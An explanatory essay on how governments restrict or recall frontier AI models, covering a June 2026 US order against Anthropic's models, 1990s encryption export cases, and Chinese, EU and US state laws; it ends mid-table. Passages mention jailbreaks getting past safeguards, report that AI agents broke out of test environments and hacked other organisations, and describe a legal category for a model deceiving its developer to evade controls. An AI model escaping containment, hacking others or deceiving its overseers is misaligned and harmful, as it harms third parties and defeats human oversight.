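# Government restrictions on releasing a frontier AI model, and what happens when a developer goes ahead

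## What counts as a restriction, and what counts as going ahead anyway

On 9 June 2026 the US company Anthropic released its most powerful AI model in two versions, Fable 5 for the general public and Mythos 5 for vetted partners, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026). On the morning of 12 June, US officials alarmed by a report that users could get past the model's protections pressed Anthropic to take it down, but the company declined. Late that afternoon the Commerce Department sent a letter barring all foreign nationals from both versions, and within hours Anthropic had switched them off for every customer, including Americans, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

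A government restriction on release is, broadly, anything a state does to stop, delay or narrow access to an AI model. Only some of these measures carry legal penalties. Anthropic declined a request on 12 June, as any company may, and then obeyed an order, so it never defied a ban. Press reports often blur the difference between requests and orders. In July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had lifted "restrictions" on OpenAI's GPT-5.6, but also quoted a White House official as saying that "no such permission is required or granted". In *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Sobhan (2026) distinguished an order from a request, reporting that Washington had ordered Anthropic to suspend access and had asked OpenAI to limit it.

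### Models, weights and safeguards

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time, so the models that qualify change as the field advances. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment written for governments, uses the broad description "particularly capable general-purpose AI". Officials need a more precise definition. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency decides how much cyber capability makes a model a "covered frontier model". The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes the benchmarking process classified, so developers have to ask the government whether their models qualify.

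A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, often many billions of them. The weights and the architecture, which is the design that determines how the numbers combine, make up the working model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy.

Most frontier developers sell hosted access, where customers use the model over the internet while the weights stay on the developer's or a cloud company's servers. Some customers use a chat application, and others connect their own software through an API, a channel for sending requests by code. Anthropic released Fable 5 this way. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights, and others can download, run and modify the model. Meta did this with Llama 4, and the Chinese company DeepSeek did it with R1. People often call such models open source, though most of their developers don't release the training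 code and data.

Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 run on the same underlying model and differ in their safeguards, which are stronger in Fable 5, the public version, than in Mythos 5, the version for vetted partners. One important layer is classifiers, smaller AI systems that scan an exchange and block it if it looks dangerous. Anthropic set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a user who got slightly past them would still find little of use to an attacker.

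A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. This difference was central to the June dispute. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) classed the reported technique as narrow. It argued that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so recalling models over narrow ones would halt new releases across the industry. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had found four months earlier that attackers still got past safeguards at a high rate despite developers' progress. That makes "no jailbreaks at all" an implausible standard for any release.

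### What a government can undo

A government can have the release of a hosted model reversed the same day. Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. The developer can also fix a hosted model for all users at once, because they all use the same copy.

Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a determined person can still find the model rehosted elsewhere or keep it on a private disk. The developer can issue a corrected version but cannot make anyone adopt it. Users can also remove the safeguards by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on examples they choose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research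 Priorities* describes the resulting risks as spreading "internationally and irreversibly", and therefore lists testing for worst-case misuse, including deliberate retraining for harm, among the things to do before release.

Switching off a hosted model does not take back what users have already got from it, such as a list of software flaws or a store of answers for distillation (training one model on another's outputs). If thieves stole a hosted model's weights, the result could be worse than an open-weight release. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no known case of confirmed, publicly documented weight theft as of December 2025, but it was doubtful that AI data centres could hold off the best-resourced attackers. To stop people from obtaining an open-weight model, a government still has to restrict it before publication. Afterwards, the government can only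 put pressure on the developer, the hosting sites and the users.

### The instruments, from a request to sanctions

Six instruments matter for the release of a model. The table runs roughly from the mildest to the most severe.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Does it bind the developer? | Before or after release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Any official or agency | No | Either |
| Voluntary review | Government testers, by agreement with the developer | No | Before |
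| Licence requirement | In the US, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | Yes | Normally before a transaction, but it can catch a model already in use |
| Order to withdraw | A regulator with power under a statute, such as the European Commission | Yes | After |
| Court injunction | A judge, in a lawsuit | Yes, if it names the developer | Either |
| Sanctions | In the US, BIS or the Treasury | They bind those who trade with the developer | Usually after; the threat can come before |

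In a request, a government asks a developer to delay or limit a release, but the developer has no legal duty to comply. In the clearest example, two White House offices asked OpenAI in June 2026 to give GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request to an American AI company ahead of a launch. OpenAI agreed. Although the request was not legally binding, customers then needed clearance from the US government to use the model, Fortune (2026) reported.

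A threat is a warning that something worse will follow a refusal. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without details. By that account, the call was a demand with a deadline. The binding order came by letter about four hours later.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that a request is no longer a mere request when it comes from officials who have just forced a competitor's product off the market, and that since 12 June developers have needed the government's permission to release a frontier model, whatever the official language. One person familiar with the matter told Axios much the same, calling the letter "a de-facto licensing regime". In July, a White House official said that decisions about timing and scope "rest entirely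 with the companies". These claims are compatible, since one concerns what companies will dare to do and the other what the law requires. The legal test, whether a developer faces a legal penalty for refusing, is more useful for sorting cases because anyone can check it. OpenAI faced no such penalty, but we can infer little from that about how free the company felt to refuse.

In a voluntary review, a developer lets the government test a model before release, though no law requires it. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does much of this work. Executive Order 14409 calls for a framework under which developers may give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Under Section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence for releasing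 a model, but Section 5(a) leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact, including export control. Cooperation did not protect Anthropic, which had an arrangement with CAISI for testing before release and had told the government several times about the 9 June launch. A source close to the company told Axios that officials raised no objection.

A licence requirement forbids a transaction unless the government approves it first. BIS, which runs US export controls, can impose one on a single company through an "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once, without the public consultation a new regulation would need. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks BIS probably used such a letter in June. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, so the letter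 could affect Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the letter required a licence for any export, re-export or domestic transfer of the two models, with financial and civil penalties for failing to comply.

Such controls usually govern future sales. The Miami Herald observed that the control looked more like a product recall when applied to a model that customers were already using. So the June letter formally imposed a licence requirement, but its effect was close to an order to withdraw the model.

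Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, according to the Commission's *Article 93* page. The request is effectively an order, because a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the Commission's *Article 101* page. The provider gets a hearing before the fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission has had these enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026, so it could not have used them in June.

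A court injunction is a judge's order to do something or to stop doing it. A court might forbid a developer to release a model or forbid a government to restrict one. Anthropic sought the second kind of order in an earlier dispute, after the Pentagon designated it a "supply chain risk" in March 2026. One judge blocked a wider ban on government use of the company's Claude models, but an appeals court refused to pause the designation, according to NewsGhana's *US Order Forces Anthropic to Shut Two AI Models*.

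Sanctions come last in the table because of the damage they can do, although they do not order the developer to do anything. The US Entity List, for example, names foreign parties to which American exports need a licence. A developer on the list may still publish models, but its American suppliers need a licence to sell it the goods and software that the restrictions cover.

### What a developer can do in reply

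The simplest response is to comply, as OpenAI did with the request over GPT-5.6. A developer may also withdraw more than the government ordered. The June letter covered only foreign nationals and, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes, did not call for a general shutdown. Anthropic also cut off Americans because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and the order left it no time to build one.

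A developer can comply with a restriction and still disagree with it. While limiting GPT-5.6, OpenAI wrote that this sort of government access process should not become the long-term default. Anthropic obeyed the June letter and disputed its basis the same evening. A developer can also sue, but filing a lawsuit does not normally suspend an order, so the developer must keep obeying during the case unless a judge pauses the order.

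A developer can also change the model and then release it. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. A developer that has only received a request is legally free to release the changed model whenever it likes, but one under a binding order has to wait until the government lifts or amends the order, as the Commerce Department did on 30 June, unless the change takes the model outside the order's terms.

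A developer can also release only where the order does not apply. If Anthropic had been able to identify its American users, it could in principle have kept serving many of them. If the European Commission tells a company to withdraw a model from the EU market, the company could keep selling it elsewhere, unless another law prevents it. This works for hosted access, where the developer can turn users away, but hardly works for open weights, because a file that people can download in one country will soon be available in the rest.

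The last option is to refuse, and whether that is legal depends on what the developer refuses. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, formerly the administration's AI czar, said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. If that is accurate, the refusal was legal, though by Sacks's account it led to the export control. If the company had kept serving foreign users after the letter arrived, it would have disobeyed a binding order and risked penalties, even if it believed that a court would later find the order unlawful. The other options are all lawful as long as the developer complies with any order in force.

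Releasing a model from another country under threat of sanctions fits neither description. The main example is Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. A US order does not ordinarily bind a Chinese company that publishes its own model in China. However, the European Commission explains that the AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. US re-export controls can also apply to American technology overseas. Where no such rule applies, the developer breaks no law by releasing the model, but may still lose access to American chips and software as a result.

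## The encryption export cases of the 1990s

The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic drew on a body of law that the United States had used against software once before. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, and for most of its history governments and armies were nearly its only users. By the early 1990s private researchers were writing strong encryption programs for ordinary computers. The best-known ruling of the period is *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judges quoted a State Department official on the government's worry that the programs would help foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers hide their messages from American intelligence.

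The government treated strong encryption as a weapon. The Arms Export Control Act lets the president put items on a Munitions List, and exporting a listed item generally requires a State Department licence. The list covered most software that could keep information secret, with exceptions for uses such as bank machines. The department's rules exempted information that anyone could find in a bookshop or library. But *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1996), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, explains that this exemption covered only technical data about listed items, and that encryption software was itself a listed item, so publishing a program did not free it from control.

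### PGP

On 5 June 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann gave two friends PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free email encryption program, to put online. A resolution in a Senate bill that year would have forced manufacturers to build in a way for the government to read encrypted messages if it had become binding law. In *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, a statement for Bernstein's lawsuit, Zimmermann said he wanted Americans to have strong encryption before it became illegal, and that he gave PGP away so that it would spread widely.

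PGP spread further than the law allowed. One of Zimmermann's friends posted it to Usenet, a worldwide network of discussion groups, and marked the posting "US only" at his request. The tag was only advisory, as Zimmermann (2001) admitted in *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary*, but he had thought it controlled where the network sent the file. Volunteers around the world were soon improving the program, and in September 1992 they and Zimmermann released a second version in about ten languages.

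The US Customs Service began investigating shortly afterwards. A subpoena of 9 September 1993 demanded all records of PGP's international distribution since June 1991 (*PGP Customs investigation subpoena*, 1993). In November 1994, Customs officers held Zimmermann at an airport near Washington and questioned him without a lawyer. On 11 January 1996, prosecutors wrote that they would not charge him. Their letter, which his lawyer reproduced in *News Release* (Dubois, 1996), gave no reasons.

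Dubois guessed that Zimmermann might have broken no law, or that the government might have feared a judge would find that posting a program on an American site was not an export, or would strike down the export law. A defence lawyer would favour such explanations, but the law was unsettled. He had pointed out in *Dubois' correspondence* that no court had ever decided whether an internet post was an export. Neither side treated the outcome as permission. Dubois warned that exporting encryption software was still illegal, and the prosecutor, William Keane, cautioned against thinking the internet was "now free for export", a remark that McCullagh (1996) relayed from the press in *Zimmermann case is dropped*. PGP is therefore weak evidence that a developer can safely ignore a licence requirement, because Zimmermann spent three years under criminal investigation and the decision not to charge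 him set no precedent.

MIT Press then tested the rules more openly. In January 1995 it asked the State Department to confirm that it could freely export a book containing PGP's complete source code, the text of the program as programmers write it. The book used a typeface that a scanner could read, so a buyer could turn the printed code back into a working program. When no answer came, the press wrote again, saying that it would publish unless it heard back within ten days. The book came out in March, and the department still had not replied by the time of Zimmermann's declaration. When the engineer Phil Karn sought to export a floppy disk, however, officials ruled that it was a munition, even though it held essentially the same code as a book they had already cleared.

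### Prior restraint and the hydrogen bomb article

Zimmermann faced possible punishment for something he had already released, whereas the government told the mathematician Daniel Bernstein that he needed a licence before publishing. American courts are much more hostile to government bans on speech before publication, known as prior restraints, and the Supreme Court presumes that they violate the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. One worry is that speakers who need an official's permission will censor themselves to stay in favour. Another is that a licensing office can hide its abuses, since the public never sees what it suppressed.

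In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court set out three safeguards for a licensing scheme. The restraint must last only for a short, specified time, a court must be able to review it quickly, and the censor, not the speaker, must go to court and prove the case for suppression. There is also a narrow exception for national security, traditionally illustrated by the sailing date of a troopship in wartime. In the Pentagon Papers case (1971), two justices put the test as "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people.

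The government met that test once, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin. According to the court, the magazine The Progressive sent the Energy Department an article on how a hydrogen bomb works and asked it to check the facts. On 1 March the department's chief lawyer telephoned and asked the magazine not to publish. The next day officials offered to help rewrite the secret passages. The magazine replied on 7 March that it would publish unless the government promptly got a court order. The government sued on 8 March and got a temporary order the next day.

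Judge Robert Warren replaced the temporary restraining order with a preliminary injunction on 26 March. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many scientists, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one faster. He based his decision on the "disparity of risk" between wrongly delaying a magazine's article and allowing a publication that could contribute to an irreversible nuclear war. He could also rely on a specific statute, the Atomic Energy Act, which forbids disclosing weapons-design data when there is reason to believe the disclosure will harm the United States or help a foreign nation.

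The injunction bound only the magazine and the people working with it. Erwin Knoll, the editor, said in a Minnesota Public Radio recording (1979) that a Milwaukee Sentinel reporter had spent a week in public libraries and published a similar article. The injunction barred Knoll from even saying whether that article was accurate. After other newspapers published the secret material, the government gave up, and The Progressive printed its article in November 1979, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. No appeals court ruled on Warren's reasoning.

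### Bernstein v. United States

Bernstein was a doctoral student at Berkeley when he wrote Snuffle, a method for turning a hash function into an encryption system. A hash function is a standard tool that converts any input into a short fixed-size output. Export rules covered encryption but not hash functions, which Bernstein thought was absurd, and he used Snuffle to show why. The source code filled fewer than four printed pages and could not encrypt anything by itself because it left out the hash function.

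On 30 June 1992 Bernstein asked the State Department whether the Snuffle code and a paper describing it were subject to export controls. In August the department answered that Snuffle was a munition and that exporting it required a licence. He asked again in July 1993, listing five items separately, and in October the department classified all five as munitions, including the academic paper and a set of instructions in English. He sued in February 1995. Four months later the department wrote that the controls had probably never covered the paper.

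Judge Marilyn Hall Patel gave Bernstein the first victory on 15 April 1996, when she refused to dismiss the case. She saw "no meaningful difference" between a programming language and German or French, according to her opinion as quoted by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. She therefore considered source code to be speech, even though it also served a function.

On 15 November 1996, while Patel was considering her next ruling, President Clinton ordered the transfer of most commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's export list. SAN (2026) credits Patel's April ruling with pushing the administration to act, but Clinton (1996), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, gave commercial reasons, citing the growing civilian use of encryption and the market's importance to the American economy. SAN (2026) also describes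 the Commerce list as far less restrictive, but little changed for someone in Bernstein's position. Commerce normally exempted publicly available software, but it withheld that exemption from encryption, and putting encryption code on the internet still counted as exporting it unless the author took precautions to keep it from going abroad.

In the order, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products*, Clinton (1996) also tried to limit the courts' role. The order said that the government controlled encryption software for what the software could do, not for any information it conveyed. It also said that exports could do harm even where foreigners could get comparable products elsewhere, and that courts could not review that question without exposing secrets.

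On 9 December 1996, Patel struck down the State Department's licensing scheme as a prior restraint. Three weeks later, Commerce issued its own rules. Bernstein added Commerce to the lawsuit and won again in August 1997, when Patel forbade the government to enforce the rules against him or anyone else who wanted to use or publish Snuffle. But according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, she put the injunction on hold two weeks later while the government appealed, so the ruling did not immediately free him to publish.

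The Ninth Circuit panel upheld her decision on 6 May 1999, by two votes to one. The rules let officials refuse a licence whenever an export seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. The majority thought this standard hardly limited them. The rules also failed the *Freedman* test, because although Commerce had to decide an application or refer it to the president within 90 days, the president had no deadline, and an applicant who lost could not go to court. The government argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a machine directly. The majority answered that people write source code for other people to read, and that a computer cannot run it until another program has translated it into object code, the ones and zeros a processor executes. It also rejected the idea that any ability to control a machine, however slight, removes the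 protection speech would otherwise have.

The majority insisted that its decision was narrow. It wrote that much software is not expressive, and it took no position on object code. The government had not claimed that publishing Snuffle would put the country in immediate danger, so the exception Warren had used was not at issue. Judge Nelson, dissenting, thought exporting encryption code was closer to conduct than to speech, because most people want the code in order to encrypt things and cannot read it. He would have let Bernstein challenge the rules as they applied to him, without striking them down for everyone.

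The Ninth Circuit withdrew that opinion less than five months later, on 30 September 1999, when it ordered a rehearing before a larger group of judges (*Daniel Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, 1999). The government had the hearing moved from December to March 2000, and in January Commerce stopped requiring licenses for most openly published encryption source code. The court sent the case back to Patel in April without ruling on the old regulations. Bernstein argued that the new ones were still too burdensome, but in 2003 Patel found that he no longer had standing, the personal stake needed to sue.

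*The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed*, a blog post from October 2003, accuses the government of relaxing its rules whenever a court seemed ready to strike them down, and of promising not to prosecute people the rules still covered. The timing is consistent with this, though officials also had commercial reasons to loosen the rules. Bernstein got most of what he wanted without winning a final appellate ruling.

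### Junger v. Daley

A less famous case led to a lasting appellate ruling. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. In July 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs were subject to export controls. He could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a licence, but he would need one to export an electronic copy that contained the controlled code. A district judge ruled against him, reasoning that encryption code is essentially a tool.

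The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision on 4 April 2000 in *Junger v. Daley*, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The judges said that courts should still consider what code does when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it. National security can outweigh the right to speak, but the government has to show that the harm is real and that the rule will reduce it. The judges did not apply that test themselves. They sent the case back because the Commerce Department had changed its rules after the oral argument. In a comment posted under LinuxSecurity's *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed*, Junger fairly claimed that his was now the leading case on programs as protected speech.

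### What counts as published

Export rules already exempted most public information and software before these cases, and in 2000 they largely extended that exemption to encryption source code. Under the current rule, in the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software falls outside the Commerce regulations once its owner has made it available to the public without restricting how others pass it on. The owner can do this by posting it on an open website, putting it in a public library or handing it out at an open conference.

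Encryption is still subject to its own conditions. BIS's *§ 742.15 Encryption items* exempts publicly available encryption source code, even if its owner charges for products built with it. If the code uses non-standard cryptography, the publisher must email the government a copy or the code's web address. Published object code is exempt only if the matching source code meets these conditions.

Files that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make a gun or its frame stay under export control even after anyone can download them. Publication is therefore not an absolute defence, and the government has made an exception for files that matter mainly because of what a machine does with them.

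### How far the comparison with AI holds

The main similarity between PGP and an open-weight model is that nobody can recall either once it is released, and a "US only" label does little to stop either from spreading abroad.

The 1990s cases also suggest that a developer should not count on the courts to protect a release. Almost seven years passed between Bernstein's first question to the State Department and the panel's opinion, while the June 2026 order lasted 18 days. A frontier model could be obsolete before an appeals court ruled on it, and the government can moot a case by changing the rule, as it did with Bernstein and Junger. It also matters who has to sue. The government had to go to a judge to stop The Progressive, and it got its order in a day. Under a licence requirement, the developer must stop first and then find a court willing to intervene. Companies that need licences also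 have reasons to keep quiet. The Ninth Circuit cited a 1996 report in which encryption vendors said they were at the mercy of the export regulators and so avoided criticising them in public. Transformer makes a similar argument about requests to AI companies.

The comparison is weaker for hosted models, which the developer can switch off. Giving the public access to one also does not publish its software, because customers get no copy to pass on. A reporter matched the hydrogen bomb article after a week in the library, but a rival needs enormous computing power to match a frontier model, so restraining one developer before release may gain more time than Warren's injunction did.

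The free-speech rulings are also hard to apply to weights. The judges protected source code because people write it for other people to read. Nobody writes a model's weights, and a person who opened the file would see only numbers. Weights are therefore more like object code, and the Ninth Circuit left open whether the First Amendment protects that. SAN reports that Rozenshtein sees no reason to treat distributing weights as automatically protected, unlike publishing the research and source code behind them. A developer could reply that researchers study and modify published weights, and that *Junger* protects a medium for exchanging ideas even when it is also functional. That argument is stronger for an open-weight release than for a hosted model, whose owner keeps the weights secret. It was still untested in late June 2026, and a customer's lawsuit over the order against Anthropic did not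 raise the First Amendment.

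## Laws that let a government stop a release, 2023 to 2026

Legislators began writing laws for AI models in 2023, and those laws differ most on whether an official can stop a release. In China, a company needs the regulator's clearance before it opens a chatbot to the public. The European Commission cannot require advance clearance, but since August 2026 it has been able to order a model off the market. California can fine a developer for failing to publish or report required information, and New York will soon be able to, but neither state's law lets officials stop a release. Congress has passed no law of this kind for AI, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export control law instead.

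### China: registration before launch

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Under Article 17, a provider whose service could sway public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the state. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, applies this to nearly any chatbot open to the public and treats registration as a condition of launch. A company applies through the CAC's provincial office, which reviews the service and forwards the application to the CAC in Beijing. Products built on a model already registered by someone else go through a shorter local procedure.

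The tests mostly concern the model's answers. A technical standard of February 2024 listed 31 risks, including incitement against the state, discrimination and breaches of privacy. It required providers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of sampled answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. A national standard with similar tests followed in November 2025.

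The CAC had registered 302 services by the end of 2024 and more than 700 by the end of 2025. These totals suggest that it is not trying to keep the number of models down, but they exclude any applications it rejected or left pending.

The Measures set no deadline for the review and contain no appeal route, so a company that wants to challenge a decision has to rely on general administrative law. If a provider breaks the rules, officials can suspend its service or fine it under China's data and cybersecurity laws, and they can have a foreign service blocked. But the Measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, and Article 2 exempts organisations that develop a model without offering it to that public. Registration therefore gives the CAC little formal power over a Chinese company that publishes its model's weights for developers abroad.

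### The European Union: withdrawal after release

The EU's AI Act leaves the decision to launch with the company. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model meeting the test for "systemic risk", but does not need to wait for a reply before releasing it. The Act presumes that a model meets this test if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons, cyber offence or loss of control over the model. Developers of these models must also assess and reduce such risks and report serious incidents.

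The Commission's powers come in steps, and the AI Office, one of its departments, carries out most of the work. The first step is a request for information under Article 91 of the Act. The Commission can ask for the documents that the Act requires a developer to keep, and for anything else it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. It must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a wrong or misleading answer.

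If a developer's answers are not enough, the AI Office can test the model itself under Article 92 of the EU AI Act. It can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts. It must first consult a board of national representatives. The Commission can then demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means, and can appoint outside experts to test it.

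Article 93 gives the Commission the power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can demand extra safeguards only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU, but a withdrawal or recall need only be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the article requires a less specific finding for the more drastic measure. EU law also requires official measures to be proportionate, so the Commission would struggle to defend a recall without strong evidence, but Article 93 does not require it to evaluate the model first.

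The AI Office may begin with a "structured dialogue", in which the developer can offer to reduce the risk. The Commission can then make the offer legally binding and close the matter without issuing an order. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition cases, where companies often avoid a formal finding against them by promising to change their behaviour.

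Article 94, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, also gives model developers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation, including the right to be heard. Under Article 18, the authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and give the company at least ten working days to respond before taking it, unless the matter is too urgent. Anthropic's own side says the company got 90 minutes in June and no details. The Commission could also act quickly in an urgent case, but it would have to justify the urgency.

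The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million for ignoring an Article 93 measure, withholding documents or refusing access for an evaluation. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% or €7.5 million for the last two, but the Commission's text of Article 101 contains no such tier. Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. These articles do not let the Commission itself cut off a model, so its leverage over a company that refuses is mainly financial.

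The developer can challenge both a withdrawal order and a fine in the EU's courts. Recital 169 of the Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, makes all Commission decisions under the Act open to review. As in the United States, suing does not normally suspend the measure.

The Digital Omnibus, a regulation that amended the AI Act on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment and medical devices, to December 2027 and August 2028 (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The Commission's power to fine model developers still starts on 2 August 2026. For models that were on the market before August 2025, however, enforcement begins only in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

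### How far the Commission has gone

The AI Office soon used the first of these powers, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of questions. One set covered security, outside testing and monitoring models after release. The other went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

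During the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, noted that this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. Regnier did not say that the Commission intended to use this legal power against either company.

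In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had therefore used Article 91 but had not announced a withdrawal or recall under Article 93.

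The hacking incidents also raised the question of whether the Commission can act before a model is on the market. The Commission says that a developer's duty to manage systemic risk lasts from the start of a model's main training run until the model is retired. But *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, who describes the Act as "product legislation" built around placing things on the market. He says that using its powers on an unreleased model therefore "raises complex interpretive questions". Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, spoke of recalling dangerous models "placed on the EU market".

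The wording supports Gori's caution. The Commission can plausibly demand documents and safeguards during training, because the duties already apply then. But a company can hardly withdraw or recall a model it has not released, and an order restricting a model's availability in advance would be a new use of the Act. If the Commission issued such an order and the courts upheld it, Europe would come close to having the power to block a launch.

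Withdrawal is also weak because a developer can say it has shut down the offending model and moved to a different one, as Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares. Pandit would rather regulators spelled out what they may require of the developer, such as cutting a model's internet access until it has fixed a safety problem. Those requirements would still apply if the company switched models.

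The AI Office may also lack the people to make a finding in time. Forty of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according to an Agence Europe headline. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that the office have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph also notes that the Commission opened cases within months under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for large online platforms, but none of the early ones led to a fine in the first year. A frontier developer may replace its model in that time.

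### The American states: publish and report

California nearly gave its attorney general a way to stop a release. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. It would have barred a developer from releasing such a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or help cause a mass-casualty attack or similar disaster. It would also have required developers to be able to shut the model down completely. The attorney general could have asked a judge for an injunction. This process was closer to the government's suit against The Progressive than to an export licence, because the state would have had to prove its case in court.

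Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 and signed a replacement, SB 53, exactly a year later. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, and to tell the state about serious safety incidents. *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order*, an article in a newsletter critical of the AI industry, reports that the new law dropped the shutdown requirement and the outside audits. It quotes the Chamber of Progress, a trade group backed by Google, Amazon and Meta, as concluding that SB 53 "does not impose any meaningful safety duty".

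The law's definition of an incident also covers a model that deceives its developer, outside a test, to get around its controls in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. The newsletter therefore overstates when it adds that a company has nothing to report until someone is hurt or a catastrophe has occurred. A developer that reports such an incident may still keep the model on sale.

New York followed California. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to the same newsletter, Governor Kathy Hochul crossed out much of the text and substituted language that Axios called "nearly verbatim" to SB 53. The final law keeps a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California's.

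| Bill or law | What became of it | Could the state seek to stop a release? | Deadline for reporting incidents | Largest civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed, September 2024 | Yes, through a court | 72 hours | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for repeat violations |
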